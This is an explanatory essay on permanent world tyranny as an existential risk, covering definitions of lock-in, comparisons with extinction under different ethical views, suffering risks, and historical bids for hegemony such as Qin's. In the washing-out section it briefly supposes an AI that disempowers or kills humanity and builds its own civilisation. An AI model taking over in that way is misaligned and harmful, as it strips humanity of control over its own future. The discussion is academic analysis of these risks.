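# Permanent Rule by One Power as an Existential Risk

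## What is a locked-in bad world order?

Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most familiar example. Another is a locked-in bad world order, in which people survive under a system so bad and so secure that they never escape it. In the simplest case, one government rules the whole world and abuses its people. There is no other state to fight it or take in refugees. Its army and police are loyal, and its subjects cannot organise against it. People may live this way for thousands of years, farming, raising children and paying taxes, unable to remove the government or make it less harsh.

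Unlike a bad world government, a tyranny in a single country can be corrected from outside. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), competitors may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, science and technology from abroad eventually filter in, and more successful societies give would-be reformers a model to copy. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, draws on the same contrast to predict that a global totalitarian regime could last longer than any earlier one and could also be more oppressive.

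### Catastrophe, totalitarian regime, hegemon, singleton

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by extinction or by leaving survivors in a bad state they cannot escape. The definition goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which describes outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The damage must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an "endurable" disaster, because humanity could eventually recover from it. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

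A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that demands complete subservience from its population and enforces an official ideology. Such a regime can be monstrous without threatening humanity's future. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts how the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people during its four years in power. But the regime fell, and it never ruled most of the world. The danger to the long-term future comes from stable totalitarianism, which is totalitarian rule that lasts many centuries, millennia or forever.

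Writers disagree by several orders of magnitude about how long a bad world order must last to count as locked in. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2008), considered a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more, while other researchers set the threshold at millions of years. The threshold affects what counts as an existential catastrophe. If a tyranny ended after a thousand years and humanity then had millions of good years ahead, some forty generations would have lived and died under oppression, but most of humanity's potential would be intact. On Bostrom's definition, that is an endurable disaster, not an existential catastrophe.

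A hegemon is a state or coalition far stronger than all others, whether or not it governs them. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), uses the term broadly to include a dominant country, a dominant company, an allied coalition or a global government.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A hegemon that lets other countries run their own affairs may lack that control. Even a government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

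| Term | Must it cover the world? | Must it be bad? | Must it last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Totalitarian regime | No | Yes | No |
| Hegemon | No: it must outmatch all others, but may govern only itself | No | No |
| Singleton | Yes, and everything else within reach | No | No, though it can block threats to itself |

A singleton can be benign. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a moral code that spreads everywhere because people who follow it favour others who do. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a good one might deliberately keep different kinds of society alive within it as insurance against going wrong. It could also prevent arms races that separate states cannot stop. Bostrom worried that if a singleton went bad, the whole civilization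 would go bad with it.

A bad world order also doesn't have to be totalitarian, though totalitarianism gets most of the attention because history has examples of it. MacAskill points out that rulers with sufficiently advanced technology might design the population to approve of them. They would not need to watch or coerce anyone, so the usual marks of totalitarianism would be missing, but the world could still be terrible. Bostrom's 2002 paper even allows for a stagnant social equilibrium that permanently blocks progress without any world government.

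### Three accounts of lock-in

The usual word for the permanence in these scenarios is lock-in, which is hard to define. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) described losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. On his account, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, rejected this definition because it relies on somebody's ability to make a change. To apply it, one has to specify whose abilities matter and what options they have. They put prediction in its place. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if two things are true:

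- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability.

Suppose, for instance, that three blocs with incompatible doctrines each have a one-in-three chance of shaping the long-run future. If one of them wins a war and the chance that its doctrine prevails for good rises to 98%, the war was a lock-in event. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take these probabilities to be what a hyper-informed observer would predict after watching millions of civilisations similar to this one, while still treating things like the weather as random.

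Their definition of lock-in covers much more than tyranny. It includes human extinction, as well as a future in which independent groups colonise space in so many directions that global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, which is close to the opposite of a world government. They use the term global value lock-in for the narrower case where values become fixed. This happens when powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before a certain time, but afterwards all of them hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Global value lock-in need not last for ever, but it must last millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is.

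MacAskill regards this as the best definition available but still finds the term awkward. It is unclear how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. He also considered defining a locked-in state as one that persists with high probability, but that would exclude a society stuck in a changing pattern, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", and looks for events that could easily not have happened and whose effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change the expected value of the future.

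To see the differences, imagine a dictator who rules the whole world, does not age, and commands complete obedience. The dictator could bring in free elections with a single order but never will.

This world is almost impossible for the subjects to change but easy for the dictator to change, so it is unclear whether it meets Ord's definition until someone decides whose options count. The natural fix is to count only the subjects' options. This works as long as the subjects want to be free, but not if the dictator has shaped them to love the regime. They might then be able to overthrow it, in the sense that nobody would stop them, but have no wish to try. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had this kind of difficulty in mind when they mentioned entities created to dislike certain changes. MacAskill has a related complaint that people who could alter society but never do are among the central cases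 that "lock-in" ought to capture.

Under the prediction-based definition, the dictator's rule is clearly locked in, because an observer who knew the dictator's character would forecast no elections, this year or in a million years. The lock-in began when that forecast became safe, perhaps on the day the last rival surrendered. If the dictator were mortal, the observer would have to stay uncertain, because a successor might have other ideas. But the definition also covers a world that most people would admire, in which a society has reflected on its values for centuries and remains open to new arguments but is unlikely to change its mind. That society's future is as predictable as the dictator's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish such a thoughtful society from a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess. Anyone who uses it has to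 judge separately whether what became fixed is bad.

MacAskill's approach also counts the dictator's rule as lock-in, provided that somebody better could easily have won. But if every possible course of history led to the same dictatorship, the outcome would not be path-dependent, so his approach would not count it. The 2023 definition would not count it either, because an observer who knew the dictatorship was inevitable would have had no uncertainty to lose. The subjects would be just as trapped. Ord's definition handles this case better than the others because it considers only whether people can escape, regardless of how they became trapped. MacAskill's exclusion of inevitable dictatorships makes sense given his purpose. He was answering the objection that the effects of anything people do now will disappear over time, and people cannot influence a future that was coming regardless.

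The prediction-based definition seems the most useful of the three for working out when a bad order becomes permanent. It covers rulers who could reform but won't, and it draws attention to particular moments after which the range of likely futures shrinks.

### Rulers, institutions and values

The unageing dictator combines a person in power, a set of institutions and a set of values, which need not last together. Most real regimes that outlast their founders do so through institutions. North Korea's Kim dynasty has ruled for more than 75 years under three successive leaders.

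Institutions can also persist while values change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that nothing can change except a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A world constitution like this might last for a million years and leave each generation free to change its mind about almost everything else. This is lock-in, but it may well be desirable, since some stability may be needed to keep bad values from taking permanent hold.

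A regime's values can also outlast the regime itself. MacAskill asks what would follow if either the United States or China became the global hegemon after the creation of a superintelligent AI that reliably did what its makers intended. In either case, the system of government might later change dramatically, but which country had won could still matter in the very long run. He considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any individual or regime.

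If he is right, the fall of a dictator is weak evidence that a society has escaped, because a coup that replaces him with someone who holds the same beliefs changes very little. A dictatorship might also survive for centuries without locking in its values, if its rulers keep changing their minds about what their power should be used for.

### Emergence, domination and entrenchment

80,000 Hours breaks the danger down into three requirements. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or at least a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. The same breakdown works for bad regimes that are not totalitarian.

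These three conditions don't have to arise in that order. A benign world government might exist for a long time before a totalitarian movement captured it, so domination would come before the bad regime. Or a government might first make itself impossible to remove at home and only later become the hegemon, a possibility MacAskill raises for countries that use AI to enforce a constitution. The danger requires all three conditions to hold at once, however they arise. An estimate that considers only conquest by an existing dictatorship will therefore miss some of the routes.

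The phrase "a substantial part" makes the second requirement weaker than it might seem. A regime that held a third of the world for ever would ruin an enormous number of lives, and it could influence matters that affect everyone, such as who governs space. But the other two-thirds would still have a future, and the regime would still face the outside pressures that Bostrom described. Those pressures make it harder to judge whether such a regime could remain entrenched than whether a world government could.

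Totalitarian regimes have emerged many times, and some exist today, but none has become permanent or come close to dominating the world. According to 80,000 Hours, past regimes fell to some mixture of outside enemies, internal resistance and succession problems.

### How the idea entered the study of existential risk

Bostrom's 2002 paper (first released in 2001) describes two versions of the scenario. In one, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement dominates the world, uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt, and permanently stops technological progress. In the other, an intolerant world government has advanced technology but allows only a small part of the good that technology could bring. Bostrom's 2005 note is a write-up of informal remarks on singletons that he published in 2002.

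Caplan (2008) then brought in the history of actual dictatorships in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited. He had previewed the argument on Econlib in 2005. The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century mostly collapsed quickly, and Caplan asked whether this was a lucky accident. If it was, and if future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes, totalitarianism would be among the most important global risks to prevent. He thought the mistakes had a lot to do with succession, and he saw any movement towards world government as the main political danger.

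Ord's 2020 book gave the idea a much more prominent place than Bostrom's paper, which had listed the two bad world governments among more than twenty scenarios. Ord made "unrecoverable dystopia" one of three basic kinds of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value. As an entry on the EA Forum explains, Ord divided such dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. The most familiar sort is a tyranny imposed by a few on everybody else.

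## How does it differ from human extinction?

Extinction and a permanent world tyranny would both destroy humanity's long-term potential, which is why Bostrom and Ord put them in the same category. Unlike extinction, a tyranny might leave billions of people alive who could one day get rid of it. Some tyrannies could still be so cruel that an empty world would be better, and people who agree on all the facts may disagree about which outcome is worse.

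### Where rule by one power belongs

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes by what happens to technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that a civilisation could feasibly have. He listed four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
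- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that falls far short of what was possible and that nobody can repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

They correspond roughly to the "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers" of Bostrom's 2002 paper.

Permanent rule by one power could belong to any of these classes except extinction. That paper describes two bad world governments. One stops technological progress, which would be permanent stagnation, and the other wastes its advanced technology, which would be a flawed realisation. If a free and advanced civilisation fell to a tyrant after ten thousand good years, that would be subsequent ruination.

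Stagnation could also end in extinction, because a stagnant regime would never build the defences that a mature civilisation would have. Bostrom cited an estimate that an asteroid or comet at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. A regime that held technology back for a million years would face about two such impacts on average, though most impacts of this kind would probably be too small to kill everyone.

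Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Rule by one power nearly always falls in the last category. A war for control of the world might cause a collapse, but a government can hardly control the whole planet without ships, records and a working economy.

Ord called a dystopia "enforced" if some of its inhabitants want it and impose it on the rest. The EA Forum entry gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known fictional case and North Korea as arguably a local one. In an undesired dystopia, nobody can stop a system that nobody wants. The entry uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone obeys because they expect everyone else to. Such a system needs no ruler, but a world government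 could work the same way if each of its officers wants to stop but expects to be shot for suggesting it.

A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants favour. The blog post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* reproduces Ord's examples, which include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one that never recognises some serious form of injustice. A single power might produce such a world by persuading its subjects or by designing subjects who approve of it.

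### Survivors, speed and recognition

Human extinction leaves no humans who could reverse it, whereas a tyranny has subjects who might resist and a ruler who might change their mind. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could later give up power or think hard about how to use it, but he doubts that this would happen, partly because a dictator never has to answer opposing arguments.

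Unlike extinction, permanent tyranny leaves survivors, and some of them would want it to continue. Almost nobody would gain from the death of everyone, but a ruler, an army and a privileged class could gain a great deal from permanent rule, so they would work to establish and defend it. People trying to prevent tyranny therefore face opponents with ordinary motives, whereas the threats of extinction come mostly from accidents, recklessness and a few fanatics.

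Even when a tyranny ends, some of the damage may be permanent. Bostrom treated the annihilation of one people as a local disaster because the rest of humanity goes on. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the perpetrators of genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the earth, and that this fits Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk. The objection is correct about what the perpetrators want. If a world power exterminated several peoples and then collapsed, no later government could bring them back. But whether the crime destroyed humanity's potential depends on what the remaining people could still achieve, which might be almost everything. Because the category of existential risk concerns damage to humanity's whole future, it is a poor guide to how grave a crime was.

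Speed is a less reliable difference, because either event could be fast or slow. Extinction could come suddenly in an engineered pandemic or take several generations, and a takeover could be a one-night coup or a long series of emergency laws. The bigger difference is that a takeover need not cause a visible disaster. Bostrom and Ćirković suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would make an event a global catastrophe, while 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a transition to a totalitarian regime might involve little bloodshed or economic damage. It could then be an existential catastrophe without being a global one, so anyone watching only for mass deaths would miss it.

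People might also fail to recognise permanent rule for a very long time. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) described a case she called "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Humanity might spend the rest of its existence believing that it would soon recover.

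In a desired dystopia, people may have all the relevant facts and still see nothing wrong. Their values would have to change before they could recognise the catastrophe, but the regime has fixed those values.

### Putting values on the outcomes

To compare the losses, suppose humanity could have a good future lasting a million years, with a total value of 100, and that immediate extinction has a value of 0. Suppose also that value accumulates evenly over time, and that a regime that falls leaves no lasting damage.

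| Future | Value | Loss compared with the good future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good future | 100 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 100 |
| Permanent regime under which life is slightly worth living | 10 | 90 |
| Permanent regime under which life is worse than nothing | −50 | 150 |
| The same cruel regime, ending after 10,000 years | 98.5 | 1.5 |

The last figure comes from splitting the million years in two. The regime lasts for 1% of the time and contributes 1% of −50, or −0.5. The other 99% contributes 99. Ten thousand years of misery is longer than all of recorded history, but on this scale the loss is one hundredth of the loss from a permanent regime. The cruel regime would have to last about 667,000 years to do as much damage as extinction.

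So permanence accounts for nearly all the difference between a terrible period of history and an existential catastrophe. However long it lasts, a regime can be worse than extinction on this scale only if life under it has negative value. A 1% chance of the permanent cruel regime, for example, would be as bad as a 1.5% chance of extinction.

MacAskill's Forethought essay gives one reason to worry that a world government could be worse than extinction. He argues that the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a person might torture enemies for entertainment. But most people could still have lives worth living under a cruel ruler, since torturing a thousand enemies would barely change the average life in a population of billions. For total wellbeing to be negative, the cruelty would have to reach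 a large part of the population, or the regime would have to depend on something like mass slavery.

The value of 100 for the alternative is also generous. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) put the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expected the future to be worth less than 10% of the best feasible one if humanity survives. If the expected future is worth only 10, extinction loses 10 points and the permanent cruel regime loses 60, which makes the regime six times as bad as extinction instead of one and a half times. The mild regime, also worth 10, loses nothing by this measure, though it removes the chance of anything better.

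MacAskill used the same estimates to compare two kinds of work. Eliminating the 20% chance of not surviving would gain 20% of 10 points, or 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% of the missing 90 points, or 72, which is 36 times as much. Most of those 72 points could come from improving futures that are already free and fairly pleasant but fall far short of the best, so this does not mean that tyranny is 36 times as serious as extinction.

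### How much must humanity lose?

It is often uncertain whether a real catastrophe is permanent. Greaves tested definitions of existential catastrophe against a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has only about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. She thinks this should still count as an existential catastrophe.

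Definitions based on lost potential have trouble with a dictatorship that humanity could still escape. If humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has barely reduced it, because humanity could still escape and reach that future. On that reading, even extinction might not destroy humanity's potential, since physics allows an extremely small chance that a random quantum fluctuation would bring everyone back.

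Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On her definition, an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E[V] − E[V if C happens] > α × (E[V] − E[V if humanity painlessly dies out now])

Here V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value and α is some large fraction. The event must reduce expected value by more than α times as much as immediate extinction would. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

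If overthrowing the regime worth 10 would restore the full 100, a 1% chance of escape gives an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10, or 10.9. The loss is 89.1, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but falls just short if α is 90%. For the cruel regime the loss is 148.5, which counts at either threshold, so the exact threshold only matters for tyrannies that leave people with something of value.

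A takeover can pass this test and still turn out to be temporary. If the unlikely revolt succeeds, Greaves suggests calling the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. If we instead define the catastrophe by what actually happens, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe, though nobody could have known that at the time. The expected-value definition seems more useful for deciding what to prevent.

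Secret lock-in raises a different problem, about when the catastrophe happens. Suppose the resistance finds proof that the regime is permanent. Anyone who heard the news would become much more pessimistic about the future. If the formula measures how the future looks after hearing the news, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds that odd, because the damage happened at the takeover. Her solution is to count only the loss an event would cause. Finding the proof would not make the regime any more permanent, so it causes no loss.

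She also considers using objective chances, which a good theory of politics might provide, as when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. On that approach, the catastrophe happens when the chance of recovery drops, whether or not anyone knows it. Her reservation is that someone would have to say which theory to use.

A definition based only on expected value would count some short-lived catastrophes as existential. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, tortures them all, and dies, and life then returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss would be as great as that from extinction. Greaves regards the case as unrealistic and suggests that a definition could exclude it by requiring permanence. This requirement would keep attention on realistic threats, but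 it would have nothing to do with how bad the event was.

### How the ranking depends on ethics

The scale above treats the value of a future as a single number, which hides a moral disagreement. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Extinction is then very bad because it prevents a vast number of good lives. A permanent regime that leaves life barely worth living is nearly as bad, and one that makes life worse than not existing is worse than extinction.

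Under the total view, even a pleasant world can also count as a dystopia. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian might object to a world in which everybody permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Nobody would suffer much, but the world would contain a tiny fraction of the possible happiness.

Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Greaves notes that it is much less clear how bad extinction is on these views. Extinction cuts short the lives of people who already exist, which is terrible. But people who would have been born later never exist, so they lose nothing.

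Tyranny is more complicated than extinction because it has future victims. A world takeover would change who has children with whom, so after a few generations its subjects would be people who would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the takeover made them worse off. A strict person-affecting view might therefore count only the harm to people alive at the time of the takeover. Extinction would then probably be worse than a mild permanent tyranny, since losing one's life is usually worse than losing one's freedom.

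Most people with person-affecting views would judge the case differently if later generations had lives worse than nothing. They often accept an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable person is bad even though failing to create a happy one is not. They would then count the misery of every future generation against the cruel regime, but only the present generation's losses against extinction. The cruel regime would be much worse than extinction, by a wider margin than on the total view.

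Suffering-focused views give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. To show how much this matters, we can split each future on the scale into happiness and suffering. The split below is invented, but with equal weights it gives the same totals as before.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Equal weights | Suffering counts 4 times | Suffering counts 10 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
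| Good future | 110 | 10 | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild permanent regime | 40 | 30 | 10 | −80 | −260 |
| Cruel permanent regime | 10 | 60 | −50 | −230 | −590 |

If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, even the mild regime is worse than extinction. Any weight above four thirds gives the same result, and above 11 the good future is also worse than extinction. The first result doesn't require an extreme view. MacAskill, who is mainly interested in making good futures better, estimates in draft work that bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. He still suspects that pursuing the best futures is a higher priority than preventing the worst. He expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of terrible things, and he finds the worst futures hard to work on.

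Some people also think that humanity's early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. Their view is a problem for Greaves's formula, which uses extinction as the benchmark for how bad an event must be. If extinction is not very bad, even a minor setback could count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that these people would need a different benchmark, but adds that they are still likely to regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

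The cruel permanent regime is therefore a catastrophe on every view considered here, while extinction is a catastrophe only on some. The case for preventing such a regime doesn't depend on the claim, which many people reject, that it matters whether future people come into existence. The ethical views diverge on the mild regime.

### The overlap with astronomical suffering

People who give special weight to suffering often work on s-risks, or suffering risks. The usual definition, from 2017, was a risk of suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which specialises in the subject, later changed this to suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering. Under the old definition, a utopia that filled the galaxy could count as an s-risk merely because its vast population sometimes had headaches.

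S-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, overlap with existential risks, but neither category contains the other. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* lists stable global totalitarianism as a possible example of both, since it could keep billions of people in slavery-like conditions for many generations. Painless extinction would destroy humanity's potential without causing astronomical suffering. Astronomical suffering could also occur without an existential catastrophe. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, someone who thought the happiness outweighed the suffering might say that humanity had fulfilled its potential.

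A tyranny confined to the Earth might not meet the 2017 definition. Suffering so far includes that of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and even a very long-lived regime might not cause vastly more. The scale could become astronomical if the regime settled other planets or created huge numbers of digital minds that could suffer. Even a popular world government could cause such a catastrophe if neither it nor its people recognised that the digital minds they were using could feel anything.

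### Do the effects of tyranny wash out?

All the comparisons above assume that a tyranny can last about as long as extinction does. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, doubt this. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes their objection that the effects of almost everything people do, except causing or preventing extinction, eventually fade. Empires fall and doctrines change, so who ruled the world in 2100 may make no predictable difference a million years later. On this view, every tyranny belongs in the temporary row of the first table, and preventing extinction is far more important than preventing tyranny.

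MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not guarantee that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in one slot. He thinks civilisation could settle too, because the limits that stopped earlier rulers from controlling the future, such as death and the inability to choose their successors' values, may not last. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

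The roulette wheel analogy shows that a turbulent process can come to rest, but not that history is such a process. Friction slows a wheel, but the forces that would settle history in MacAskill's argument are mostly technologies that nobody has built yet. His reply depends on whether those technologies arrive and work as he expects, so the objection remains strong against any tyranny that has to rely on the methods of past ones.

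In his Forethought essay, MacAskill also argues that the objection would weaken the long-term case against AI takeover, which many people who accept the objection want to prevent. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so the universe would not be empty. Anyone who thinks this outcome would be bad in the long run must judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. Somebody who can make that judgement has no obvious reason to refuse to compare a future under American hegemony with one under Chinese hegemony. They could answer that human futures are much more alike than human and AI futures. MacAskill accepts that this may be true, but argues that human futures still vary dramatically in value.

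He argues that the effects of extinction might also fade over time. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop high intelligence and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing human extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and only partly whether anyone does.

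These replacements might be better or worse than humanity. If there is no way to tell, one could assume they would be equally good on average. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that preventing extinction might then be worth about 75% less than it first appears. If both chances are exactly one half, the figure is the same, because the chance that neither replacement arrives is a half times a half, or 25%. On the earlier scale, the expected loss from extinction would be 25 points instead of 100. If the disaster killed all life on Earth, only aliens could replace humanity, and the expected loss would be 50 points.

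A permanent tyranny might leave less room for a replacement civilisation than extinction would. Its subjects would still occupy the Earth, so no other species would have much chance to build a civilisation there, and a regime with advanced technology might keep aliens out of the surrounding region. If it excluded both, the loss from the mild regime would still be 90 points, more than three times the loss from extinction. This result depends on MacAskill's personal probability estimates. It also assumes that the replacements would be as good as humanity and that the regime would be strong enough to exclude them, though aliens powerful enough to settle the galaxy might remove it.

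## Has one power ever come close to ruling the world?

No state has ever ruled the world. The British Empire, the largest in history, held about a quarter of the world's land and people at its peak around 1920. But single powers have several times conquered nearly every state they had regular dealings with. Qin did this in China by 221 BCE, and Rome had done it around the Mediterranean by 30 BCE. The Habsburgs, Napoleon and Germany tried to do the same in Europe and failed. These regional contests are the closest thing to evidence about whether one power could take over the world.

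### The theory that rivals will combine

Balance-of-power theory predicts that attempts to rule the world will fail. It assumes that states want to survive and have no higher authority to protect them, so when one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others should act to counter it. Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1979, distinguished two ways of doing this. States can form alliances (external balancing) or build up their own strength (internal balancing), often by copying the weapons and institutions of the state they fear.

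In a related argument, the political scientist Robert Gilpin says that each new territory eventually costs more to conquer and brings in less. Armies weaken as they move farther from home, an effect known as the loss-of-strength gradient, and conquered territories need garrisons and officials.

A small example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose five states have strengths of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15. The strongest could beat any one of the others, but together they have 70 against its 30. Now suppose they don't help each other and it conquers the two weakest. If it can use all of their strength, it grows to 60 and the two survivors have only 40 between them, so an alliance would come too late. If it can use only a third, because the rest goes to garrisons or never reaches the treasury, it grows to 40 and the survivors together can still match it. The outcome therefore depends on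 how soon the rivals combine and how much strength a conqueror gains from its conquests.

The rivals have good reasons to delay. Fighting the strongest state is expensive, and everyone benefits from its defeat, including those who stayed at home, so each state would prefer that another do the fighting. A state may also stay neutral, try to appease the aggressor, or join it for a share of the spoils, which scholars call bandwagoning.

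### Testing the theory outside Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so European history cannot show that the theory applies elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of other systems, two of them on Rome. The table lists the leading power in each system and summarizes what happened to it.

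| System | Leading power | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | Dominated most of the region, then collapsed |
| Greece, fifth century BCE | Persia | Failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| India, about 600–232 BCE | Magadha, later under the Maurya dynasty | United most of the subcontinent |
| China, 656–221 BCE | Qin | Conquered every rival |
| Mediterranean | Rome | Conquered every major rival on its shores |
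| The Americas, 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas | Each dominated its own region until Spain conquered it |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Led a long-lasting hierarchy of states |

The researchers tested two claims. The first was that a system should contain at least two great powers most of the time. The second was that states facing a possible hegemon should respond with alliances, military build-ups and imitation. They examined states' behaviour separately because a conqueror might win despite determined balancing, in which case part of the theory would still be right. They counted an alliance as balancing only if its members aimed to check the potential hegemon. They classed a state that joined the strongest power against a local enemy as bandwagoning, however dangerous that enemy was.

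Kaufman and colleagues also used "hegemony" in a narrower sense than MacAskill does. They meant effective control over another state's foreign policy, so a power can have hegemony over a larger or smaller part of a system. They classed a system as hierarchical if one power dominated most of it politically and militarily. Rome qualifies under this rule even though it never controlled the Parthian Empire to its east or the larger German tribes.

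Hegemony was a repeated outcome. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, a journal article from the same project, that the cases contradict any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. Scholars may know about Assyria and Rome precisely because they won, so the sample favours successful empires and is a poor guide to how often a bid for hegemony succeeds. This bias matters less for the theory, since a universal law fails if there are several clear exceptions.

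The political scientist Daniel Nexon reached a similar verdict after reviewing four books on the subject. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he concluded that the stronger versions of the theory did not fit the evidence. He thought a weak version might, if it claimed that states feel pressure to balance but not that balance results. That version gives little reason to expect that rivals will always stop a would-be world ruler.

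### How Qin conquered its rivals

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2004) compared ancient China with Europe between 1495 and 1815. Both regions had many independent states that exchanged envoys, formed alliances and fought constantly. For three centuries China also behaved much as balance-of-power theory predicts. From 656 BCE, Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei rose in turn, but rival alliances or the burden of expansion stopped each of them.

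Until 356 BCE Qin was one of the weaker great powers. It lay on the western edge of the system and had recently lost important territory to its neighbour Wei. It then began reforms, many of which it copied from Wei and other earlier contenders. Qin removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. It set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything above subsistence, and conscripted the whole male population. Soldiers could earn land and honours for victory, and faced torture or death for desertion.

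These reforms turned Qin from a cautious state into an aggressive one. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE, or 7%. Between 356 and 221 BCE it started 51 of 95, or 54%, and won 47 of them.

Qin's rivals did try to balance against it through a policy called *hezong*, which emerged in the 330s and 320s BCE and called for the weaker states to unite against the strongest. But they also wanted each other's land, and in 27 of the 95 wars in the later period, Qin's six main rivals attacked one another. Qin started 51 wars, and other states responded as allies only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage.

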